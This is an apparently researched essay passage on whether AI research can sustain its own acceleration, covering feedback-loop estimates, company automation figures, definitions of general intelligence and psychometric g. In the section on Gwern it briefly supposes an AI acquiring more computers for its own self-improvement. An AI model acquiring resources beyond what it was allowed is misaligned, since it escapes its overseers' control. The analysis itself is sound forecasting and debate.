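Cunningham and colleagues describe this process as a loop. Higher algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more research effort raises efficiency further. Progress accelerates by itself when:

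return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

If the product is below 1, growth slows down. If it is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate.

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, measured while progress is steady. A return of 1 means that effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. The other two terms are elasticities that together determine how much extra effort the loop supplies when efficiency rises.

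Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1. They use an estimate that efficiency triples each year, and calculate that research effort also grew about threefold a year, in line with staff numbers at leading companies and the supply of AI chips. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they compare models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the compute used to train them. Scores rise by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of training compute, so doubling compute adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect.

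With these values, the product exceeds 1 if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are one point apart, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research more productive by over 15 per cent.

Nobody has measured that effect directly. As a rough substitute, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. At the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16 points earlier, studies hadn't clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it grew by ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. To reach the threshold, it would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

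Cunningham and colleagues think that even 9 per cent is very likely too high. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and a survey of technical workers by METR found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Research effort also rises by less than staff productivity, because research needs experiments too. If labour has a weight of one-third and the elasticity of substitution is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per ECI point.

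The response is probably rising, though. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points can hide such a change. Suppose Claude made staff 1.3 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all 16. Each of the last eight points would then have added about 14 per cent, just short of the threshold.

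### How uncertain the threshold is

The 15 per cent threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table below uses other estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research | Rise in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
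| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining, used in the calibration) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all methods) | 2.1 | 7% |

The self-reported 9 per cent is already above the threshold if efficiency grows tenfold a year. But if the small-scale rate is a better guide to progress on a fixed stock of chips, the threshold is more than 36 per cent. Companies now run many more AI coding agents, so research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower the return.

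Spending offers another way to estimate the response of research effort. Suppose the value of AI labour is K × C^q, where K is the compute that runs AI researchers, C is their capability and q measures the value of better researchers relative to more researchers. If companies divide their money efficiently, the response equals q times the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older estimates imply that q is between 0.15 and 0.3. If q is 0.3, running AI researchers would have to take up just over half of research spending to reach the threshold. If q is 0.15, even spending the whole research budget on running them would fall just short.

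Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low, so this method also puts current progress below the threshold. But the estimates of q combine two studies of different tasks and older models, and better judgement about which experiments to run might be worth much more than these estimates suggest.

### Whether ideas get harder to find

Critics of the intelligence explosion expect the return to research to be low or to fall. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish get caught first. He cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of computer chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip capacity kept doubling about every two years. Drug research shows a similar decline. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation,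 led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s.

Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the people working on it. He grants that AI systems could cope better with one cause, the growing amount of knowledge a researcher must master.

However, the chip figures are weaker evidence against acceleration than they seem. Chip capacity doubled every two years for 43 years, or about 21 times. Research productivity fell 18-fold over that period, so keeping up the pace took 18 times the research effort, which is just over four doublings. The return to research was therefore about 5 doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort. If chips had done their own research, and twice the capacity had meant twice the research effort, progress would have accelerated despite the falling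 productivity.

Thorstad raises a separate objection that doubling computing capacity doesn't usually double the useful work done. The number of transistors on leading chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

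Chollet has made a similar claim about science as a whole, that it progresses at a roughly linear rate while its funding and workforce grow exponentially. In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten modelled how a self-improving machine would progress under such diminishing returns. He assumed that the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of the machine's intelligence. Intelligence at time T then grows roughly like T × log T. Between T = 100 and T = 200, it would rise about 2.3-fold, compared with twofold for linear growth.

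Felten's evidence for the assumption was computer chess, where ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. He acknowledged that nobody knows whether designing machines is like chess in this way, but he found the similarity very plausible and thought that the possibility alone cast real doubt on Good's "unquestionably".

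The chess example depends on how skill is measured. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64 per cent of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, and nothing in the data makes either one the true measure of skill. Claims about science have the same problem because discoveries have no agreed unit.

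Cunningham and colleagues' condition avoids the problem. ECI scores also rise roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, but the condition depends only on how much research effort a gain in efficiency eventually produces. If the scale had twice as many points, the same efficiency gain would add twice as many points and each point would add half as much effort, so the total effort added would stay the same.

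### Small gains with large effects

The essayist Gwern replies to several arguments from diminishing returns in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. In one, the writer Ramez Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. By his calculation, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could do better by copying itself. He also objects that Naam keeps the AI's resources fixed, whereas a capable system can try to get more computers if each step needs more computing than the last.

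Gwern adds that a small advantage can have large effects when it applies repeatedly. In 2016 the best chess program had an Elo rating of about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2882. Based on these ratings, the program would win about 94 per cent of single games and about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches against him.

Gwern's broader example is the brain. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever, and humans have about 113 times as many as a cat. Despite these diminishing returns, humans have transformed the planet. This is a good argument against the view that diminishing returns would make advanced AI unimportant, but a much weaker one about speed, because evolution took a very long time to produce those brains. Gwern claims only that intelligence could end up well above the human level, not that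 it would grow without limit.

### Acceleration that doesn't last

Thorstad mainly demands evidence that fast growth would continue. He accepts that research sometimes speeds up for a while, especially in a new field, but an intelligence explosion requires growth over many orders of magnitude. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares such models to a 1960 forecast that extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026.

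Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls. Suppose a training process has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that part's compute to almost nothing, the whole process would become at most twice as efficient. Progress would then stall until someone found a way to improve the other part. AI systems are likely to help most with parts that are cheap to test, so the parts that need expensive trials would limit overall progress.

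### Estimates for software research

Eth and Davidson's Forethought report tries to measure the return to research from past progress in software. It defines the return as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. After full automation, a return above 1 leads to an explosion, because Eth and Davidson assume that doubling the quality of software has the same effect as doubling the number of AI researchers. They collected these central estimates, mostly from Epoch AI:

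| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate for image recognition, which they consider the most relevant, has a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for algorithms in general is the roughest. It comes from dividing a 28 per cent yearly improvement by 7 per cent yearly growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

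Eth and Davidson raised these figures to a range of about 1 to 4 because the studies leave out improvements made after training and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency, each of which might double the return. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the past gains came while researchers had ever more computing power for experiments. Researchers could also find easy improvements at each new scale, which they couldn't do with a fixed stock of chips.

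The size of both adjustments is a matter of judgement, and the final range includes values above and below 1. Suppose software takes one month to double when full automation arrives. With a return of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With a return of 2, the next doublings take about 21, 15 and 11 days. By day 77, software has improved 16-fold, compared with about fourfold with a return of 0.7.

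*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* questions the assumption that better AI is equivalent to more AI. Taken literally, the benchmark model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of weaker researchers can replace a much better one, running more copies of the same system will achieve less than Eth and Davidson's model predicts, and improving the system may achieve more.

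### Revenue that pays for more trials

A company with better AI can earn more money and buy more chips, so its budget for trials can grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with a technological one, in which progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive. In its model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns.

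In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. A second finding is that bottlenecks don't prevent this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Both findings depend on extensive automation, so a critic who doubts that AI systems will soon be able to do all software research could accept the model and still expect no explosion in growth.

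Cunningham and colleagues' version of the economic loop makes it possible to see how much money might contribute. Revenue helps by paying for larger training runs, which raise capability directly, and by paying for experiments and AI researchers, which raise efficiency. The contributions add up. Suppose, for illustration, that compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending and that each ECI point raises a company's budget by a fraction y. Leaving out data, and using the self-reported 9 per cent for research effort, the condition is:

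0.56 + 6.5y + (2/3 × 6.5y) > 1

The core loop contributes 0.56, and the condition holds if y is more than about 4 per cent. With the more cautious estimate of 3 per cent for research effort, the core loop contributes only 0.19, and y has to be at least 7.5 per cent.

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If ECI scores rise by 12 to 15 points a year, that is 7 to 9 per cent growth per point. On these numbers, the economic loop could push the total above 1, even though the core loop is too weak to do so alone.

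But this calculation assumes that better AI caused all of the growth in revenue. Some of it would have happened with unchanged models, as more businesses learned to use them. Research budgets also depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. The calculation further assumes that compute grows in proportion to the money available, although chip factories, power stations and data centres take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. For such reasons, they expect economic loops to be slower than the core loop, and they warn that spending on AI research could eventually outgrow what the economy can support.

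The reply that AI revenue can fund more trials is therefore consistent with much of the trial-cost argument. Progress still depends on resources for trials. Better AI can increase those resources, but only as fast as investment and construction allow. Because this acceleration depends on growing compute, it isn't self-sustaining.

### What companies report about their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* points out that the real productivity gain is unclear. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, particularly if experiments are the bottleneck.

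Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, comes closer to measuring what the core loop requires. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, based on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. But the company has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it can attribute to AI.

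These findings are compatible. Suppose Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and at no cost, and people spread their time over the remaining 74 per cent. Research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work before the pace could double. AI could be contributing even if the pace is unchanged, because ideas get harder to find and steady progress takes more effort each year. But an unchanged pace does count against reading the 26 per cent as a sign that acceleration has begun.

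OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding work suggests that the company finds these systems increasingly valuable, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

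Even clear evidence that AI progress is speeding up wouldn't settle whether it could sustain its own acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models self-improvement with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for infections. This number is the extra research productivity that a gain in capability produces, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Only productivity that survives testing and reaches the next model counts. If the number is above 1, small gains grow from one generation of models to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade.

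In Burtsev's basic model, more compute or more staff speeds up progress without changing this number. A company could therefore advance very quickly through heavy spending, without any self-amplification. Self-amplification could also be under way while progress still looks ordinary, because it starts slowly. The time needed to develop each new model also limits how fast amplification can proceed. If the number is 1.5 and each generation takes six months, an initial gain can't double in less than about ten months, however much research the company does between generations.

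Measurements at a single company could also miss amplification that depends on several companies. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, so neither could sustain acceleration alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's published methods, shared software and departing staff, the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is enough to sustain acceleration.

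## What "general intelligence" means, and whether theory rules it out

Models of self-sustaining acceleration usually describe an AI system's capability with a single number that can keep rising. Critics who deny that general intelligence exists doubt that this number measures anything real. Whether they are right depends partly on what "general intelligence" means, and writers use the term in at least three ways.

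### Three meanings of the term

The broadest definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. After comparing many psychologists' definitions, they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. Their formula for universal intelligence is:

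Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. E contains every environment that a computer program could describe, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.

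IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, because it can only play chess, which is a fairly complex environment. An agent that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score. Much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, so some learning algorithms might do better than people.

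Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only asymptotically computable, which makes a practical test hard to build. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Changing it lengthens each description by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small, but even 10 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the principle behind the weights, Occam's razor, which favours the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

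Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) refer instead to the tasks that people do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task humans can. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. These definitions cover different tasks. Repairing a roof is economically valuable work, but Hassabis would probably not count it as a cognitive task.

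The third meaning concerns learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, but one needs 100 games and the other a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A program that played well only because its designers had written in a winning strategy would show no intelligence of its own.

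*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on this idea. The benchmark counts the actions a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen and compares that number with human performance. The count excludes computation between actions, so a system could need few actions and still be expensive to run.

Chollet's definition is the most relevant to trial-and-error costs, because a system that learns efficiently needs fewer trials in a new domain. The other two definitions count success however the system achieves it. Legg and Hutter explicitly accept as intelligent an agent that looks up every answer in a huge prepared table. By Chollet's definition, that agent would show no intelligence, because its builders supplied the answers.

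The choice of definition can therefore decide whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a system can know more than an educated adult and still do very badly on unfamiliar reasoning puzzles. It warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems meet them, while tests of learning efficiency may measure only skill at one type of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

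### The no-free-lunch theorem

The main theoretical argument against general intelligence is the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready published a version for search and optimisation in 1997, and similar results apply to prediction. If every possible problem counts equally, all methods do equally well on average, so none does better than random guessing.

A small example shows why. A yes/no function on three inputs assigns a 1 or a 0 to each input, so there are eight possible functions: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. A learner sees the first two values and has to predict the third. Whatever it sees, exactly two functions fit, and they differ in the third value. After 01, for example, the function could be 010 or 011. If all eight functions are equally likely, any rule for predicting the third value is right half the time.

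Now suppose that the inputs are three rising temperatures and that a 1 means a material has melted. A material that has melted at one temperature will also have melted at any higher one, so a 0 can never follow a 1. Only 000, 001, 011 and 111 remain. The rule "repeat the second value" is wrong only for 001, so it succeeds three times in four if these four functions are equally likely. Its failures on the other four functions, where it is right only once, would offset this success, but those functions never occur.

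This rule works as well for predicting whether a beam has broken under increasing loads, or whether a battery has run flat after more hours of use, as it does for melting. The theorem rules out a method that succeeds on every possible problem, but one method can still work in many domains if they share some structure.

Most of the problems the theorem averages over have hardly any structure. There are 2^100 sequences of 100 zeros and ones, but fewer than 2^90 programs shorter than 90 bits, so such programs can produce fewer than one in 1,000 of the sequences. No method can reliably beat guessing on sequences without a pattern, so a system that is good at finding patterns loses little by failing on them.

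Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they give simple environments more weight. They illustrate the preference for simplicity with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would continue it with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58 for k = 5. Both continuations fit the four numbers. People reject 58 because they expect simple patterns, and this expectation helps them because the world contains many.

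Another limit applies even if problems aren't all counted equally. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, mentions theorems showing that no computable intelligence can perform well in all environments. In one proof, for any program that predicts a 0 or a 1, there is an environment that runs a copy of the program and outputs the opposite of its prediction, so the program is wrong every time. This rules out a perfect universal predictor that a computer could run, but few real problems contain a copy of the system trying to solve them.

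### Chollet's argument from the environment

Chollet relied on the theorem in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, to argue that intelligence is situational, meaning that it exists only in relation to particular problems, a body and an environment. Human intelligence is specialised in being human, as an octopus's is in being an octopus. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to use eight arms, because it comes prepared for hands, a mouth and eyes on a moving head. Children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. Chollet therefore argued that improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't raise a factory's output. Mind, body and environment would have to develop together.

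Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He argues that some methods are more general than others in the world we live in, and uses predictions about a biased coin to explain why. One method always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. Another, Laplace's rule, learns from the flips so far. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of:

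(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Suppose the coin does land heads 73 per cent of the time. After 73 heads in 100 flips, Laplace's rule gives 74/102, or 72.5 per cent, almost as good as the specialised method. If the coin lands heads only 7 per cent of the time, Laplace's rule gives about 8 per cent after 100 typical flips, while the specialised method still gives 73. Laplace's rule is more general, and its generality reduces its accuracy only a little after enough flips. A person is more general still, and can also recognise a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails.

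The same example applies to the octopus. Yudkowsky suggests that the part of the brain that controls movement might be permanently fixed, like the 73 per cent method. Or it might be like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also starts at 73 per cent but can still learn. With a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the rule's estimate would typically fall to 40 per cent after 100 flips and 13 per cent after 1,000. Being prepared for one situation makes it slower to adapt to another, but it still adapts. People could also use their whole intelligence to control an octopus-like robot from a console, as they do when they fly aircraft.

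Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's argument wouldn't prove that humans can't greatly outperform chimpanzees. Both species depend on their bodies and environment, yet only humans have walked on the Moon. This is a strong reply to the claim that a better brain achieves little by itself, although human culture also contributed much to the Moon landings.

Chollet and Yudkowsky agree that a general learner needs some experience of each new problem, but Yudkowsky objects to the inference that it needs a lot. He thinks an AI might learn to use an octopus's body in three days rather than three decades. He points to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that played the board game Go against itself for three days and became far better than any human. But a trial in Go, like one in chess or a coin flip, takes little time or money, whereas a drug trial takes a lot of both. His examples make broad learning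 plausible, but we can infer little from them about how much time or money it would take in domains where each observation is slow or expensive.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay in a post on the blog Windows on Theory. He accepted that influential people have rarely owed their influence to intelligence alone, and he found it unhelpful to focus on "intelligence" in debates about AI risk. But he disagreed about the pace of progress, arguing that science has been accelerating because people use its results to build better tools for science. This kind of acceleration doesn't require any one machine to have general intelligence.

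### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

The argument returned in December 2025, when Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides of the dispute that followed. LeCun argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because people can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

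Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and current AI models come close to this. He added that people had invented chess and built 747s with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

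The condition "given enough time" greatly weakens the claim about learning anything computable. Legg and Hutter point out that trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually solve a problem without much intelligence. A system could therefore be general in Hassabis's sense and still need too many trials to be useful. Chess and aircraft are better evidence of generality, because people with ordinary brains invented them in a limited time.

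Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answer that a finite brain can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. A complete table for a yes/no function of 100 yes/no inputs has 2^100 entries, or about 10^30. Most such functions have no description much shorter than the table, so no brain could store them. But these functions have no useful pattern, so being unable to learn them hardly matters. Echolocation, which bats do well and people do poorly, is a better example of a human limitation because it is a useful skill.

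Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. A system that divided a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none left for each. This is convincing if every task needs its own share, but when tasks have something in common, learning one can reduce the energy needed to learn the next. They accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share structure and can do harm when they compete for the same capacity. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much a broad system loses, because the amount can't be derived from the no-free-lunch theorem.

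Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a replacement for AGI. Such a system could learn to outperform humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. They say their proposal is closest to Chollet's definition, but they object to his use of the word "general" and to measuring progress against people.

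A system that met this definition would be able to learn a wider range of tasks than any human, so the proposal is compatible with very broad and powerful AI. Its main prediction is that specialised systems will perform better than broad ones. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, and doubt that a system that also folded laundry could match it. They make an exception for a broad system that contains specialised parts and sends each task to the right one.

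They also agree with the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that take advantage of growing computing power tend to beat those built on human knowledge of a domain. On this view, developers may be able to use the same general methods for proteins and laundry but would still benefit from focusing a system on one of them. If so, progress in learning methods could spread across many domains, but each domain would still need its own training and tests.

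### Whether intelligence fits on one scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept that systems can be more or less general but argue that any ranking of them by a single number is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many goals and environments and no correct way to weight them, and different weights can produce different rankings. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would make.

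Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 30 at handling everyday objects, while system B scores 60 in both. With equal weights, they tie at 60. If mathematics counts for 70 per cent, A wins by 72 to 60. If it counts for 30 per cent, A loses by 48 to 60. The ranking depends on the weights unless one system is better at everything.

*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* defends the ordinary use of "intelligence" by comparing it to "strength". Claiming that Mike Tyson is objectively stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger would go too far, but strength is still a useful concept. Similarly, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler because he is better at arithmetic, riddles, reading and much else. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be more intelligent than people in the same sense, since he defined it as better than them at every intellectual activity. But Chilson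 and Schwitzgebel point out that an exponential curve of rising intelligence needs a scale on which to plot the growth.

They expect AI systems to keep a mixture of strengths and weaknesses instead of surpassing people at virtually everything. They also conclude that, in testing, neither a bizarre mistake nor a high IQ test score is enough to prove whether a system has broad ability.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik also denies that general intelligence exists, in people or machines. She argues that minds have different abilities that can work against one another. Young children are good at exploring and learning how the world works, while adults are better at using what they know to reach their goals. If so, improving one ability may weaken another. This may matter less for AI, because a company can run one system to explore and another to act on what it finds.

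### Disagreements about words and about facts

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues disagree, arguing that ability with language isn't enough. They mention the "coffee test", proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. If a definition covers only cognitive tasks, a machine could fail this test and still count as generally intelligent. That part of the disagreement is about definitions, but how well current AI systems cope with unfamiliar problems is a factual question.

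The other disputes can be divided the same way, by replacing "general intelligence" with what each side means by it and checking whether they still disagree.

| Dispute | About words | About facts |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun and Hassabis | Whether "general" describes the range of things people can learn | How much a finite system loses by covering more domains |
| Chollet and Yudkowsky | Whether to call an ability "general" if it works only in a world with structure | How much experience a good learner needs in each new domain |
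| Chen and colleagues, and Goldfeder and colleagues | Whether general intelligence has to include physical tasks | How well current systems cope with unfamiliar problems |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel, and those who use a single scale | How much weight each ability should have | How closely different abilities rise and fall together |

LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than their language suggests. Both accept that finite systems have to specialise, and neither thinks people can learn every computable task. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that wording matters when it sets the goal of a whole field, because trying to imitate people could lead researchers to neglect useful tasks that people can't do. That is a reason to choose a definition carefully, but it isn't evidence that broad ability is impossible.

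The factual disagreement between Chollet and Yudkowsky matters most for recursive self-improvement. If a system that is good at AI research could learn medicine or engineering from little new experience, its gains would spread quickly to those fields. If it needed many slow trials in each field, progress there would lag, even if everyone agreed that the system was generally intelligent.

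## Evidence on general and specific abilities in people and other animals

Psychologists have studied for more than a century how strongly different abilities correlate, mostly by giving many tests to the same people. They have also studied whether practising one task makes people better at others. Test scores describe differences between people, while training studies track changes within a person, so even strong correlations among abilities don't guarantee that practising one will improve the others.

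### The general factor in test scores

Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), compared pupils' results in four subjects at a preparatory school with their musical ability and their ability to tell similar notes apart. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. All 15 of Spearman's correlations were positive:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
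|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes it as one of the most replicated findings in psychological science.

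Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved quantities, or factors, that could account for such a table. If there is only one factor, a measure's "loading" is its correlation with that factor, and multiplying the loadings of two measures predicts the correlation between them. Loadings of 0.95 for classics, 0.86 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.74 for mathematics, 0.69 for pitch and 0.65 for music reproduce all 15 of Spearman's correlations to within about 0.06. For example, the predicted correlation between classics and music is 0.95 × 0.65, or 0.62, and Spearman observed 0.63.

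Squaring a measure's loading gives the share of its variance (how much people's scores differ) that the factor accounts for. In this example the share is 90 per cent for classics, 42 per cent for music and 62 per cent on average. The factor is usually called g. For modern test batteries, which cover a wider range of tasks, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) put the typical share at around 40 per cent in *The evolution of general intelligence*. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40 to 60 per cent. The rest comes from narrower factors, such as verbal or spatial ability, and from whatever is unique to each test. Burkart and colleagues add that g predicts school achievement, job performance and health better than specific abilities do on their own.

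### How separate processes can produce a general factor

Spearman attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The bracketed words allow for explanations that don't involve a single general ability, and later researchers have developed at least three of these.

Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that the mind has many small processes and that each test draws on a sample of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that any two tests will share some processes, so their scores will correlate. Suppose there are 100 independent processes of equal importance, and each test uses a random half of them. Two tests will share about 25 of their 50 processes, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. A single factor would then account for about half of the variance. But with ten tests, the chance that all of them use a given process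 is one in 1,024, so there is probably no process common to them all.

In the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, abilities start out independent but help one another to develop. A larger vocabulary may help a child to reason, for instance, and better reasoning may help the child to work out what new words mean. A simplified version with two abilities is:

x₁ = K₁ + 0.2 × x₂

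x₂ = K₂ + 0.2 × x₁

x₁ and x₂ are the levels that the abilities finally reach, and K₁ and K₂ are the levels that each would reach without help from the other. Even if K₁ and K₂ are completely uncorrelated across people and vary equally, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of about 0.38. With many abilities, such correlations would produce a general factor although no general ability was there at the start.

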